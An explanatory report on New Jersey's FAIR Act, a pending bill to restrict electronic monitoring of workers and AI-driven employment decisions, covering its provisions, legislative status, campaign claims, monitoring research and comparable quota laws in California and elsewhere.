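# New Jersey's FAIR Act: the bill to limit AI monitoring and automated decisions at work

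## What the FAIR Act is and how the campaign for it began

The FAIR Act is a bill before the New Jersey Legislature that would limit how employers use software to watch workers and make decisions about them. It would bar employers from monitoring off-duty workers and forbid decisions on hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal based wholly or decisively on an AI system's output. Before using such a system, an employer would have to obtain an independent study of it and tell workers about it. Workers could appeal an unfavorable decision to a human, and could sue. Other provisions cover government jobs and public benefits. The bill has not passed. An Assembly committee discussed it on 16 November 2026 but did not vote.

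The FAIR Act consists of two companion bills, S4075 in the Senate and A4981 in the Assembly. Its backers call it the Fair AI Regulations at Work Act, which the campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ, shortens to the Fair AI Regulations Act. Neither name appears in the official synopsis, which the bill-tracking service LegiScan reproduces in *New Jersey Legislature*. The synopsis covers only the use of "artificial intelligence-based systems for electronic monitoring" in employment and public services. Curtis Brodner (2026), in *NJ lawmakers weigh new limits on AI use in business decisions*, a report for the Jersey Vindicator, describes broader limits. They apply to employment decisions as well as monitoring, and to automated systems that don't use AI, such as keystroke loggers, which record typing.

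### The basic terms, in one warehouse

A warehouse might give its pickers, the workers who collect the items in each customer's order, scanners that record each item, the time of the scan and the length of any pause. This is electronic monitoring, which means collecting information about workers' activity with software, cameras, sensors or other devices instead of by direct observation. A supervisor who stands at the end of the aisle and counts boxes is using the older method, direct observation.

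Each picker at the warehouse has to pick 100 items an hour. This is a productivity quota, an amount or speed of work that the employer requires and measures workers against. A program compares each picker's scans with the quota and ranks everyone on the shift from fastest to slowest. In the hiring office, another program scores job applicants from 0 to 100 based on their applications, and the recruiter interviews only those who score at least 70. Both programs are automated decision systems, software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision used to judge people.

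The company can use the rankings and scores to make employment decisions, which are decisions about a person's work such as hiring, pay, discipline or dismissal. An employment decision that harms the worker is an adverse action. Rejecting the applicant who scored 62 is an adverse action, and so is giving a picker a written warning after a slow week, even if the software doesn't send the warning itself. *Not Fired by a Robot* (Jon Gelman, 2026) quotes the Senate text of the bill, in which the ban covers decisions based "exclusively or determinatively" on AI outputs. The word "determinatively" seems intended to cover a manager who signs every letter but never looks past the ranking.

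The company probably bought both programs from a vendor, a firm that supplies monitoring tools or automated decision systems to employers. According to a section-by-section article on S4075 by Gelman, a workers' compensation lawyer, the warehouse could not switch them on until an independent assessor had produced an impact assessment, a study of the system's effects and risks. The report would go into a public registry at the state labor department, and workers and their union would get 60 days' advance written notice.

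A picker who later received a warning could ask to see the data behind it and appeal to a trained human reviewer with authority to overrule the system. If the company had broken the rules, the picker could also sue without waiting for a government agency to take up the case, which is known as a private right of action. The vendor could be liable alongside the warehouse.

### Progress in the Legislature

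Senator Andrew Zwicker, a Democrat and a physicist by training, is the FAIR Act's prime sponsor in the Senate. Max Pizarro (2026), in *Trenton Tackles AI in the Workplace as AFL-CIO Launches FAIR Act Campaign*, calls him the legislature's "go-to guy for AI". Zwicker previously sponsored the New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning automated employment decision tools*, a bill on bias audits of hiring software. Assemblywoman Heather Simmons, also a Democrat, sponsors the FAIR Act in the Assembly.

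Zwicker introduced S4075 on 4 May 2026, and it went to the Senate Labor Committee. The Assembly version went to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Gelman dates that version 7 May, while FastDemocracy's tracking page, *A 4981* (2026), lists 4 May. Gelman's date may be the better one, since the article dates the two bills separately and the tracking page lists no actions, votes or texts.

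Neither bill had left committee when Gelman wrote on 27 September. On Monday 16 November, the Assembly committee considered A4981 along with three other AI bills. According to Brodner, the committee advanced the other three, which concern insurance claims, tenant screening and mortgage lending. It heard competing testimony from unions and business groups on A4981 but did not advance it. The bill is still pending, at the same stage as in May.

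Before the bill can become law, the committees have to release it, the Assembly and the Senate have to pass the same text, and Governor Mikie Sherrill, a Democrat who took office on 20 January 2026, has to sign it. The New Jersey State AFL-CIO, the federation of unions behind the campaign, greeted her inauguration as the start of a new era for the labor movement. That suggests good relations, but it does not commit her to signing the bill.

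New Jersey's legislature works in two-year sessions, and a bill that has not passed by the end of its session lapses. Zwicker's earlier bill on hiring software lapsed this way. BillTrack50's *NJ S2964* (2024) records that it entered committee on the day it was introduced, 18 March 2024, and lists it as dead on 12 January 2026, with no step in between. The FAIR Act belongs to the 2026–2027 session, so on the same calendar its sponsors have until about January 2028 to pass it before they would have to introduce it again.

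Most New Jersey bills end this way. LegiScan counts 12,136 bills introduced in the 2024–2025 session and 708 completed, a little under 6%. In the seven sessions before that, going back to 2010, the share was between about 4% and 7%. The actual odds are somewhat better, because LegiScan counts companion bills such as S4075 and A4981 separately even though the sponsors want only one law. The FAIR Act is also getting more attention than the usual bill, with both versions on LegiScan's list of the ten most monitored in the state. That doesn't show that people support it, since they also monitor bills they fear.

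The bill would take effect 18 months after enactment, as Gelman notes, so even quick passage would not change warehouse work for some time. The rules would take effect in July 2028 if the bill were signed in January 2027, or in the middle of 2029 if it were signed in the last days of the session.

### The launch on 24 September

The New Jersey State AFL-CIO had AI on its agenda before it had a public campaign for this bill. More than 400 delegates representing 1,000 unions attended its convention on 16 and 17 June 2026. The headline of the federation's announcement, *New Jersey State AFL-CIO Announces 2026 Endorsements* (Insider NJ, 2026), also reports that it was starting a legislative campaign on artificial intelligence.

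The FAIR Act's public launch was a press conference on 24 September outside the Statehouse Annex in Trenton, the state capital. Charles Wowkanech, the federation's president, spoke on behalf of roughly one million union members, according to Gelman. In June the federation itself had said "one million members and their families", so its membership may be smaller. Laurel Brennan, the federation's secretary-treasurer, appeared with Wowkanech, as did the bill's two sponsors and Senator Shirley Turner, another Democrat.

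Wowkanech asked the Legislature to pass the bill, saying, "No one should be fired by a robot." His main argument was that working people bear the losses when an algorithm gets something wrong, while developers collect the rewards. He also said that AI is already in New Jersey's workplaces and that a small group of technology billionaires is writing the rules for it.

Wowkanech also said that labor is not against AI, and acknowledged that AI can make work safer and more productive. The campaign likewise says on its website, "The FAIR Act doesn't prohibit AI." This is accurate, based on Gelman and Brodner's descriptions of the bill. The warehouse could keep its scanners, ranking program and applicant scores, but it would have to meet conditions before using them, and some uses would be prohibited.

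The speech set out seven ground rules, and Gelman matches each to sections of the Senate bill. Five cover how employers treat the workers they monitor or judge: no monitoring outside working time, no discrimination by AI, safe quotas that workers know about beforehand, human oversight of decisions, and protection of workers' data. Another calls for transparency and audits. The last applies only to public employers, who would have to bargain with unions over AI that is likely to reduce employment. A slogan about robots firing people therefore describes only part of the bill, because many of its provisions would apply even in a workplace where no one lost a job to software.

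Wowkanech called training the first step and the FAIR Act the next one. The federation, Rowan College of South Jersey and the state's Department of Labor and Workforce Development planned to start a training programme in October 2026, with a grant from the department. The partners describe it as the first statewide AI training programme in the country that workers and unions helped to build. The programme and the bill do not depend on each other, since the grant was in place while the bill was in committee.

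On the same day, Zwicker was promoting a separate bill, S4458, which would make companies report job cuts due to AI and reward them for retraining workers (Bergeron 2026, *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill*).

### Where the campaign's numbers come from

At the launch, the federation said that nearly half of employed New Jerseyans use AI at work. The campaign's website has the same claim and adds that nearly a third must use it in their jobs. In the launch statement, which Pizarro reprinted, the first claim links to a survey by the National AI Opinion Monitor, a project led by researchers at Rutgers, the state university.

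That survey, described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, covered 5,154 adults across the United States between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Among those with jobs, 44% said they use AI for work, up from 32% in late 2024, and 31% said their job requires it. The 44% and 31% are evidently the campaign's "nearly half" and "nearly a third", but they are national figures, and the university's announcement gives no separate figure for New Jersey.

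The same project has a New Jersey figure from the year before. Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* describes a survey of 1,728 state residents between 30 July and 18 August, alongside a national sample of 5,139. The survey took place in 2025, since ROI-NJ's *Rutgers researchers find broad adoption of AI in N.J* (2025) reported the results that December. The wording also differed a little, because the reported figure counts people who use AI for work at least weekly.

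| | New Jersey, summer 2025 | United States, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Employed adults who use AI for work | 41% (at least weekly) | 44% |
| Employed adults whose job requires AI | 28% | 31% |

The campaign could have cited the state's own numbers, which would have supported its case almost as well. Use was rising so fast nationally that New Jersey's shares for 2026 may well be as high as the national ones the campaign cited. But nobody at Rutgers has published the state's 2026 shares, and the campaign presented a national result as a state one. The sample also calls for some caution. The researchers recruited people online through a market research company, using quotas for traits such as age and race instead of random selection, and then reweighted the answers to match the population. This method is common, but it leaves more room for error than random sampling, particularly on a question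 about using technology.

The website's headline, that a third "of New Jerseyans are required to use AI at their jobs", has a plainer mistake. It leaves out the word "employed", which appears in both the matching headline on AI use and the smaller text below. Without that word, the figure also covers children, retired people and everyone else without a job. If half the population works, 31% of workers is between 15% and 16% of residents, about half the share in the headline.

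Even with a corrected headline, there would be a larger problem, because the survey question is about workers who use AI, while the FAIR Act is mostly about employers who use it on workers. A warehouse picker who never opens a chatbot may still spend every shift being ranked by a program, and an accountant may use a chatbot all day without any software judging the work. Required use is also most common among the highly educated. In the New Jersey survey, 44% of people with graduate degrees said their job required it. The campaign's headline figures therefore show that AI has spread through working life, but give almost no indication of how many people in the state are scored, timed or screened by an algorithm.

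Other results from the Rutgers surveys bear more directly on the bill and mostly favour it. In the 2026 survey, 76% of American adults said employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and Rutgers reports that fewer than 6% disagreed. 34% would let AI assist with hiring if it did not make the final decision. Fewer than one in ten would let it make that decision without human supervision, and support for leaving final decisions to AI was just as low in the 2025 New Jersey survey.

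## Electronic monitoring and worker data

Monitoring software on an office computer usually runs in the background. It records which program or website is open and for how long, and some products also save a screenshot every few minutes. The software then sorts the time into categories, counting an hour in a spreadsheet as productive and an hour on a shopping site as unproductive. It calculates each worker's daily percentage of productive time. Managers see the percentages on a dashboard and can often click through to the screenshots. Some employers let workers see the dashboard, while others never mention it.

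The usual monitoring device in a delivery van is a telematics unit, a small box that combines satellite positioning with a motion sensor. It records where the van is, how fast it is going and how sharply it brakes. Many fleets also point a camera at the driver and use image recognition to check for a phone in the hand or closing eyes. The dispatcher gets a live map, and a safety manager gets video clips and a score for each driver.

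The recordings are mostly accurate, but the conclusions software draws from them are less reliable. A driver who brakes hard to avoid a child may lose as many points as one who was following too closely. An analyst who works on a problem on paper for half an hour may appear idle. Unions have noticed the difference. *July 2026 Lunch and Learn Electronic Monitoring and Surveillance in the Workplace* (2026), a set of training slides from AFSCME, a public employees' union, includes a sample contract definition that covers the "analysis" of workers' activity as well as its collection.

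Estimates of how common monitoring is depend on what researchers count. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) reports an OECD survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% said their firm used at least one program to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. That figure is an upper limit on the share of firms that monitor workers, because it includes firms that only automate shift schedules. It does not show how many workers those firms monitor. PYMNTS, a business news site, lists logistics, gig work, hospitality, grocery, healthcare and call centers as the fields where electronic monitoring and management by algorithm have spread most widely. New Jersey has many jobs in all of these fields.

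### What employers could no longer monitor

Most monitoring during working time would stay legal under the FAIR Act. A warehouse, for example, could film its aisles and track its vans on their routes after meeting the bill's assessment and notice requirements. The bans mainly limit when and where employers can monitor people.

As Gelman describes it, Section 2(d) would bar employers from electronically monitoring anyone who is off duty, on leave, or on a meal or rest break. The ban extends to "other surveillance" and to third parties acting for the employer, so a company apparently could not avoid the ban by hiring a detective to watch workers in person.

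Section 2(e) would bar employers from requiring monitoring software on a worker's own phone, computer or car. A company that wants location data from its technicians could still give them company phones, so in many cases the rule would cost it little more than the price of the phones. Because the section only bars employers from requiring the software, it seems to let technicians choose to install it, and some would rather do that than carry a second phone. But when a supervisor suggests it, it may be hard to tell whether the technician had a choice.

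Section 2(g) bars surveillance of a worker's home or personal vehicle. Gelman's summary mentions no time limit on this ban, which suggests that it also applies during paid hours. If so, the ban matters most to people who work from home or use their own cars for work.

Brodner reports that the bill would also bar employers from using monitoring tools to interfere with union activity. In testimony to a US House committee on AI and surveillance, Steffens noted that employers already have a legal duty to respect workers' right to organize, but argued that AI makes violations worse by letting employers watch workers far more efficiently and on a far larger scale. A manager once had to stand near the break room to find out who was talking to an organizer, but software can search a year of company chat messages for the word "union" in seconds.

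That search would be a clear violation if the manager then moved the organizers to the night shift. A general-purpose camera is a harder case. If the warehouse has always filmed its parking lot to deter car theft, and organizers start handing out leaflets there, the camera records everyone who takes one. Whether this counts as interference may depend on how the company uses the footage, or on whether workers stay away because they know about the camera.

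The FAIR Act NJ campaign says the bill would stop companies from spying on workers off the clock "through AI systems installed on your devices." The ban in section 2(d) is broader, since it would also apply to a simple GPS tracker with no AI and to company-owned devices.

### A company van after the shift

Section 2(d) forbids employers from monitoring off-duty employees. For example, if a plumber drives a company van home each evening, the employer may not check the van's tracker on Monday to find out where the plumber spent Saturday night.

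The bill is less clear about a tracker in a company van that stays on after the shift ends. If a thief takes the van at 3 a.m., the company has an obvious reason to want its location, which reveals nothing about the plumber who usually drives it. But the tracker also records the van's location when the plumber drives it to a doctor. If recording the location counts as monitoring the employee, the company would have to switch the tracker off at the end of each shift, but if only looking at it counts, a rule that nobody opens the map after hours except to find a stolen van might be enough. The ban on surveillance of personal vehicles doesn't resolve this, because the van belongs to the company.

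New Jersey already requires private employers to give written notice before using a tracking device on a vehicle that an employee operates, whether the company or the employee owns it, but the law does not limit the hours of tracking. Governor Phil Murphy signed it on 18 January 2022, and it took effect that April, according to the National Law Review, which also reports a fine of $1,000 for a first violation and up to $2,500 for each later one. An earlier version would have required the employee's consent, but legislators replaced that with notice. The law does not specify what the notice must contain, according to Inside Privacy's *New Jersey Law Requires Employers to Provide Notice Before Tracking Vehicles*.

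The law also has large gaps. According to the text on FindLaw, it exempts state and local government and public transportation systems, including private bus companies. It covers only devices whose "sole purpose" is tracking movement. On a narrow reading, as the employment law firm Littler explains, it doesn't cover a GPS app on a company smartphone, because the phone does many other things, or a fleet camera that records video and sound along with location. Employers now often use these products, so the 2022 law may already miss much of the tracking it was meant to cover.

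Under current law, the plumber's employer can therefore track the van all weekend after sending one written notice. The FAIR Act would add a limit that applies even when the employer has given notice. The change would be larger for personal cars, which employers can now track with notice, because section 2(g) would apparently forbid it. Mileage apps are likely to cause disputes. The current law exempts devices that document expense reimbursement, and many employers use a phone app to calculate what they owe employees for driving. An employer who requires that app on a personal phone may be requiring monitoring software under section 2(e) of the bill.

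### A remote worker's webcam

Suppose a customer service agent works from a bedroom on a company laptop, and the employer wants the webcam on throughout the shift. Section 2(d) clearly forbids this during breaks and outside working hours. While the agent is working, whether it is allowed depends on section 2(g). The camera also films the bedroom and anyone who walks through it, so this is surveillance of a home in the ordinary sense of the words.

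The better reading is that the bill forbids the constant webcam. The employer could reply that it is watching the agent, not the home, and that it could put a camera over the same agent's desk in an office. But if filming a person at home did not count as surveillance of the home, the ban would cover little more than filming empty rooms. The bill probably doesn't forbid video meetings, which few people would call surveillance, but a meeting that lasts all day with cameras on would be harder to classify.

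Software that records only what happens on the laptop is easier to defend because it collects nothing about the room. The agent's employer could probably use it during working hours, but could not require it on the agent's own computer.

### A camera in the break room

The wording of the ban fairly clearly covers a camera that films a break room all day, because the employer may not electronically monitor people on breaks and nearly everyone in the room is on one.

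The ban in section 2(d) applies wherever a worker takes a break. Read literally, it would make a security camera above a loading dock unlawful for the 20 minutes a picker spends eating a sandwich there, even though the camera's purpose is to deter theft from the trucks. Employers could then run cameras only if they confined breaks to rooms without them. A court would probably look for a narrower reading, but legislators could avoid the question by adding an exception for fixed security cameras.

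Bills in California and Connecticut treat workplace cameras differently. California's workplace surveillance bill would single out particular off-duty areas and allow cameras in some of them for worker safety, under conditions described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1331*. Connecticut General Assembly's *sSB1484* (2025) excludes security monitoring in common areas open to the public from its definition of electronic monitoring. That would exempt a camera over a shop floor that a cashier crosses on the way to lunch, but not one in a staff break room.

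The California bill would also let employees leave behind the surveillance tools they carry when they enter off-duty areas. In New Jersey, a warehouse picker who keeps a scanner on their belt during lunch might still generate location data, and the simplest way for the warehouse to comply would be to have everyone put their scanners on a rack first. The warehouse would still know when each break began and ended. It needs those times to pay people correctly, so a ban on recording them would make little sense.

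### An injured worker on leave

The most contested case concerns workers' compensation, the insurance that pays for injuries at work. If a picker is at home on temporary disability with a back injury, and the employer doubts that the injury is as bad as the picker says, the employer or insurer sometimes hires an investigator to film the picker outside.

Gelman notes that, read literally, the bill treats a worker on temporary disability as being on leave. Section 2(d) would then forbid the employer's investigator from filming that worker, but Gelman concludes that the bill as introduced does not settle whether the ban applies when a claim is disputed. The bill does not name insurance carriers, but it arguably covers employers that insure themselves and the investigators they hire.

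Large companies often pay injured workers' claims themselves, while small ones buy insurance. If the ban covers only employers and those acting for them, an investigator could legally film an injured worker for an insurance company but break the law by filming another for a self-insured warehouse. The ban might also cover the insurance company, since a worker could argue that it acts for the employer.

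Surveillance footage can matter a great deal in workers' compensation claims. LexisNexis' *Video Surveillance of Injured Firefighter's Activities Showed Different Picture* (2019) describes a New York claimant who said during an evaluation that he could not lift any weight or crouch. Video later showed him carrying boards and boxes and working on a machine at his home. The state's compensation board disqualified him, which was within its discretion. WorkCompCentral's *Crackdown on Tech in Workplace Could Hit Comp* (2025) reports that in California, lobbyist Jason Schmelzer warned that a ban on monitoring workers at home could have hampered fraud investigations.

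One case like the firefighter's does not show how often injured workers exaggerate, and an investigator who films an honest claimant for a week intrudes on that person's life. Someone with a bad back may carry groceries on a good day and spend the next day in bed, and the video may show only the good day. The legislators could reasonably decide either way. They could also allow filming in public places when there is a specific reason for suspicion, while keeping the ban on routinely following injured workers. The bill's current wording about leave is so broad that a court would have to decide.

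### What happens to the data

Even lawful monitoring gives an employer a detailed record of its workers' days, and workers in New Jersey currently have few rights over that record. The NJ Employment Law Firm Blog's *New Law Will Prohibit New Jersey Employers from Using Tracking Devices* calls the existing protections a patchwork. They include a 2013 law that stops employers from demanding the passwords to workers' personal accounts. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the state's general consumer privacy law doesn't apply to employment.

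Section 5 of the FAIR Act would restrict the sale and sharing of worker data. The clearest target is a vendor that collects scan rates from many warehouses and sells them to other employers, who could use them to screen applicants. But some sharing is unavoidable, since monitoring vendors often store the data on their own servers and payroll companies need to know workers' hours. How much the rule restricts sharing in practice therefore depends on its exceptions. Gelman's summary mentions no limit on how long employers may keep the data. AFSCME's sample contract terms include one, along with encryption. A short retention period is among the simplest protections because deleted records can't be stolen.

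After a breach, the employer would have to give notice within 48 hours. New Jersey's general rule is looser. As written in the New Jersey Legislature's *S52*, it requires businesses to tell affected customers "without unreasonable delay" and allows time to determine the scope of the breach and secure the system. A fixed deadline is easier to enforce, and a worker who hears quickly can freeze a bank account before anyone empties it. But after two days a company often doesn't know whose records the thieves took, so it may have to warn everyone and correct the warning later. The deadline is demanding but possible if the 48 hours run from the discovery of the breach. If they run from the breach itself, many employers would miss the deadline before they knew anything was wrong.

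Employers and vendors would be jointly and severally liable for losses from a data breach. If a thief used stolen payroll data to take $4,000 from a warehouse worker, the worker could recover the full amount from either the warehouse or the vendor, without having to find out whose security failed. The two companies would then have to divide the loss between themselves. Workers could still recover from the employer if a small vendor went bankrupt after the breach.

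### How monitoring affects workers and their work

Research on monitoring offers some support for the bill, but less than its supporters often suggest. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance, and counterproductive work behavior* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined the results of 70 independent samples and reported correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

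| Outcome | Correlation with electronic monitoring |
|---|---|
| Stress | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 |
| Performance | −0.01 |
| Counterproductive behavior, such as loafing or theft | 0.09 |

Monitored people were slightly more stressed and slightly less satisfied, and they did not perform better. The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.11, which means that monitoring accounts for about 1% of the differences in stress between people. Some of the underlying studies surveyed people only once, so they can't rule out that employers install monitoring where work was already stressful.

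Ravid and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, which covered 94 samples with 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, but found that it raises stress whatever form it takes. Workers did have better attitudes where the monitoring was more open and less invasive. These findings support the bill's general approach of restricting the most intrusive monitoring and requiring notice of the rest, but they also imply that notice alone will not remove the stress.

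Advocates sometimes make stronger claims. CommonWealth Beacon's *We need to protect workers from dangerous bossware technology*, an opinion piece supporting a Massachusetts bill also called the FAIR Act, asserts that unchecked surveillance raises the risk of accidents, injuries, and mental and physical disorders. That may be true of systems that push people to work too fast, but an average increase in stress of this size does not establish it. However, much of the research predates current AI tools. A camera that scores a driver's face all day may well be harder to bear than the call recording and computer logs in older studies.

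Although monitoring has no effect on performance on average, it works well in some cases, usually because it targets one specific problem. Pierce, Snow and McAfee's *Cleaning House* (2015) studied 392 American restaurants whose owners installed software that flagged suspicious transactions by waiters. The restaurants adopted it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that did not. Theft fell by roughly a fifth and revenue rose by about 7%, mostly because existing staff changed their behavior, not because the owners replaced them.

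Cameras in trucks have had good results too. In *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors in commercial vehicle operations*, Hickman and Hanowski (2011) followed drivers at two trucking companies before and after managers began coaching them with video clips. Risky events per mile fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. These drops are large, although the study had no comparison group, counted risky events instead of crashes, and can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of the coaching.

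Improvements in workers' behavior may not last after monitoring ends. *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (Staats et al., 2017) examined sensors that recorded whether hospital staff washed their hands. Compliance rose sharply at first but fell below its original level after hospitals stopped monitoring, perhaps because staff had come to see hand-washing as something they did for the sensor.

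The FAIR Act would leave room for most of these uses. During working time, a restaurant could check its own sales records, a hospital could put sensors on its soap dispensers, and a trucking company could film drivers in its own cabs. But section 2(g) would apparently keep a safety camera out of a food courier's personal car, even during a paid shift, and section 2(e) would prevent the employer from requiring a speed-detection app on the courier's phone. These limits would protect the courier's privacy in a car that also carries their family, but they would deny the employer a tool that may well prevent crashes.

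## Productivity quotas and time tracking

Software checks a picker against a quota by dividing the number of scans by the hours worked. It can also measure the gaps between scans. If a picker scans one item at 10:02 and the next at 10:14, the program might log most of those 12 minutes as "time off task", meaning paid time in which the device recorded no work. Office software similarly tracks keyboard and mouse activity, and marks a computer as idle after a few minutes without input. According to Brodner, union witnesses told the Assembly committee in November that workers increasingly face time-off-task metrics.

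A manager can set the target by judgment, an engineer can set it by timing the job, or a program can calculate it from how fast everyone else is working. In a system that compares workers with each other, the target rises whenever the workforce speeds up, even if no manager decides to raise it.

A quota of 100 items an hour requires a picker to pick 1,000 items in a ten-hour shift. If the picker works at exactly that speed except for 30 minutes that the scanner logs as idle, the total is 950. The measured rate is then 95 items an hour if the software includes the idle time and 100 if it excludes it.

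| Treatment of the idle half hour | Calculation | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as working time | 950 ÷ 10 | 95 |
| Left out | 950 ÷ 9.5 | 100 |

In the top row, the picker misses the quota by 5%. To reach 1,000 items, they would have to pick about 105 an hour for the rest of the shift, or one every 34 seconds instead of every 36. An employer that uses the lower rate and also penalizes time off task counts the same half hour against the picker twice. Neither number shows whether the picker was on the phone, walking to a distant bathroom or waiting for someone to fix a conveyor belt.

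The FAIR Act would limit how employers use quotas and time-tracking data. They could not set a quota likely to contribute significantly to harming workers' health and safety, and they could not punish a worker over an undisclosed quota or solely because of continuous time-tracking data. The campaign's website, FAIR Act NJ, refers to "AI productivity quotas", but Gelman describes the quota rules without that restriction, so they may also cover targets that managers set without AI.

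### When a quota is harmful

Section 2(h) of the Senate bill bans harmful quotas. Gelman summarizes the ban as covering quotas likely to "contribute significantly" to harming workers. Brodner, describing the Assembly version, refers instead to quotas likely to "significantly harm" them. The difference could decide a case, because a quota that contributes significantly to a minor injury, such as a sore wrist, might be unlawful under Gelman's wording, while Brodner's would require the injury itself to be serious. Gelman's wording is probably closer to the bill's text, since Gelman goes through the bill section by section.

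The word "likely" is harder to apply. In a hypothetical warehouse with 200 pickers, ten a year would hurt their backs at a quota of 100 items an hour, and six would at 80. The faster quota would cause four extra injuries a year, so it would almost certainly hurt somebody. But it would raise each picker's yearly risk only from 3% to 5%, and few people would call an injury likely at 5%. The ban makes more sense if "likely" refers to the whole workforce, since hardly any quota is likely to injure one particular person.

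A court would also have to decide how large a contribution is significant. Four injuries out of ten would probably be enough, but one out of ten would be harder to decide. Gelman's summary doesn't give a maximum speed or mention whether an employer must consider its most vulnerable workers. A rate that suits most pickers may be too fast for one who is pregnant or has an old shoulder injury.

### Work pace and injuries

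Faster work is likely to cause more injuries because more lifts per hour strain the same joints more and leave them less time to recover, and because people in a hurry may skip breaks or lift badly. Gelman writes that repetitive strain and overexertion claims "follow the pace" that software sets, but gives no figures.

According to WhatJobs' *Amazon Fined $5.9 Million After 59,000 Labor Violations*, Washington State fined Amazon in 2022 for "willfully" violating safety laws and noted that the company's fast pace raised the risk of musculoskeletal disorders, which affect muscles, joints and tendons. An employer can contest a regulator's conclusion like this one, and the fine does not measure how many more people get hurt at 120 items an hour than at 100.

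Amazon said in March 2024 that its injury rates had improved and that it planned to spend more than $750 million on safety that year, according to Jobs & Hire's *Amazon Busted with Over 59,000 Labor Law Violations* (2024). Even if injuries are falling, the pace of work could still cause some of those that remain, because the decline could come from better equipment.

Comparing fast and slow warehouses doesn't show whether quotas cause injuries either. A fast warehouse with many injuries may also handle heavier goods, employ more beginners or schedule more overtime, and a busy season increases both work speed and hours. A better study would track injuries in the same jobs before and after a quota change, and compare them with injuries in similar jobs where the quota stayed the same.

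California could have collected some of the data for such a study. Its warehouse quota law, *CA AB701*, required a report on quotas at warehouses with above-average injury rates. In November 2022, the California Labor Commissioner's Office completed a list of warehouses with injury rates at least 1.5 times the average, according to its *AB 701 Legislative Report*. The report has no data on those warehouses' quotas because the office had not yet obtained it.

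A New Jersey worker who had to prove that a particular quota caused injuries would therefore struggle. The word "likely" seems to set a lower standard, and an ergonomist's estimate of how much strain lifting at a given speed causes might be enough. Gelman also expects the bill's notices and impact assessments to become evidence in disputed workers' compensation claims, because they would record what the system required of the worker. They would help show how fast an injured picker had to work, though a doctor would still have to link that speed to the injury.

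### California's warehouse quota law

AB 701, which took effect on 1 January 2022, avoids much of this difficulty by protecting specific rights. A quota is unlawful if it prevents workers from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom or complying with safety standards, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)*. Bathroom time includes a reasonable time to walk there.

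If the picker's idle half hour consisted of two 15-minute rest breaks, and the picker could not work faster than 100 items an hour, California's law would prohibit a quota of 1,000 items for the shift without anyone having to prove an injury. Under the FAIR Act, the same picker would have to show that the quota was likely to contribute significantly to harming workers' health and safety. But the FAIR Act could apply to a quota that allows every break and still wears out the picker's shoulder. California's law would prohibit that quota only if it stopped the picker from complying with a safety standard.

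The California law covers only employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. The FAIR Act is not limited to warehouses, and Gelman expects its quota rules to matter in call centers and health care too. Under the California law, a worker who believes that a quota prevented breaks or safe work can ask for the last 90 days of their own speed data, and the employer has 21 days to provide it. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of the worker's first request that year, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

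New York, Oregon and Washington have adopted similar laws, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*. New Jersey legislators introduced a warehouse quota bill, *NJ A3253*, in the 2024–2025 session. It approached quotas through wage law, classing the pay and pace under an unlawful quota as an "oppressive and unreasonable wage".

California's experience suggests that enforcing a quota law takes a lot of work. In the law's first year, the commissioner's office wrote to 1,105 warehouse employers about their quotas, and only 361 replied. Investigators visited 654 employers and made 550 demands for documents. The office also received 168 reports of violations, many containing more than one allegation.

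| Allegation | Reports, 2022 |
|---|---|
| Quota prevents compliance with safety standards | 93 |
| Quota prevents bathroom use | 87 |
| Quota prevents meal breaks | 75 |
| Employer gave no description of the quota | 68 |

These complaints don't show how many warehouses broke the law. Only two people filed retaliation complaints under the law that year, which could mean that retaliation was rare or that few workers knew they could complain.

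CalMatters (2024) reports that by June 2024 California had cited Amazon and four other employers, including Sysco and Dollar General. The state's labor commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, described "overwhelming compliance" by many of the employers her office had investigated. That is hard to check, because CalMatters had asked for enforcement records in January and was still waiting for details. The state's figures count only letters, visits and complaints, so they don't show whether the pace of warehouse work slowed or fewer workers got hurt.

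### Targets that workers don't know about

Section 6(d) of the FAIR Act would bar an employer from taking adverse action over a quota that it had not disclosed to the worker in advance. SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Fined Nearly $6M over Warehouse Quotas in California* describes a statement from a workers' advocacy group in which an Amazon worker recalled being written up for missing a target by one point without knowing what the target was. The rule is simple to apply when a warehouse keeps its quota secret, and it would make that write-up unlawful.

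In California, Amazon responded that it had no fixed quotas. It told reporters that it judges each worker's performance over a long period, relative to the whole site's, and that employees can check their own performance at any time. The state rejected that argument and cited the company for 59,017 violations at two warehouses, at $100 each, according to 404 Media. KQED reported that nearly 3,000 workers were affected, so the fine came to about $2,000 per worker. Amazon appealed, and in June 2024 was still waiting for a hearing.

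California cited Amazon for failing to give workers written notice of their quotas (California Department of Industrial Relations, *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California's Warehouse Quotas*, 2024). Some coverage presented the case as a finding about injuries. Fortune (2024), for instance, reported that the state accused Amazon of working people so hard that it endangered them. García-Brower did argue that undisclosed quotas can raise injury rates by pushing workers to skip breaks. This is plausible, but the state did not have to prove it to issue the citations.

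New Jersey would face the same dispute over rankings. Suppose a warehouse announces a quota of 100 items an hour but warns the slowest 5% of pickers every month. A picker who averages 104 could get a warning because everyone else averaged 110, despite meeting the only target the warehouse had disclosed. If a ranking counts as a quota, the warning would probably be unlawful. Brodner's summary supports this reading, since it also covers undisclosed "performance standards". The warehouse could reply that it had told everyone about the 5% rule, but a worker who knows that rule still can't tell during a shift what pace would avoid a warning.

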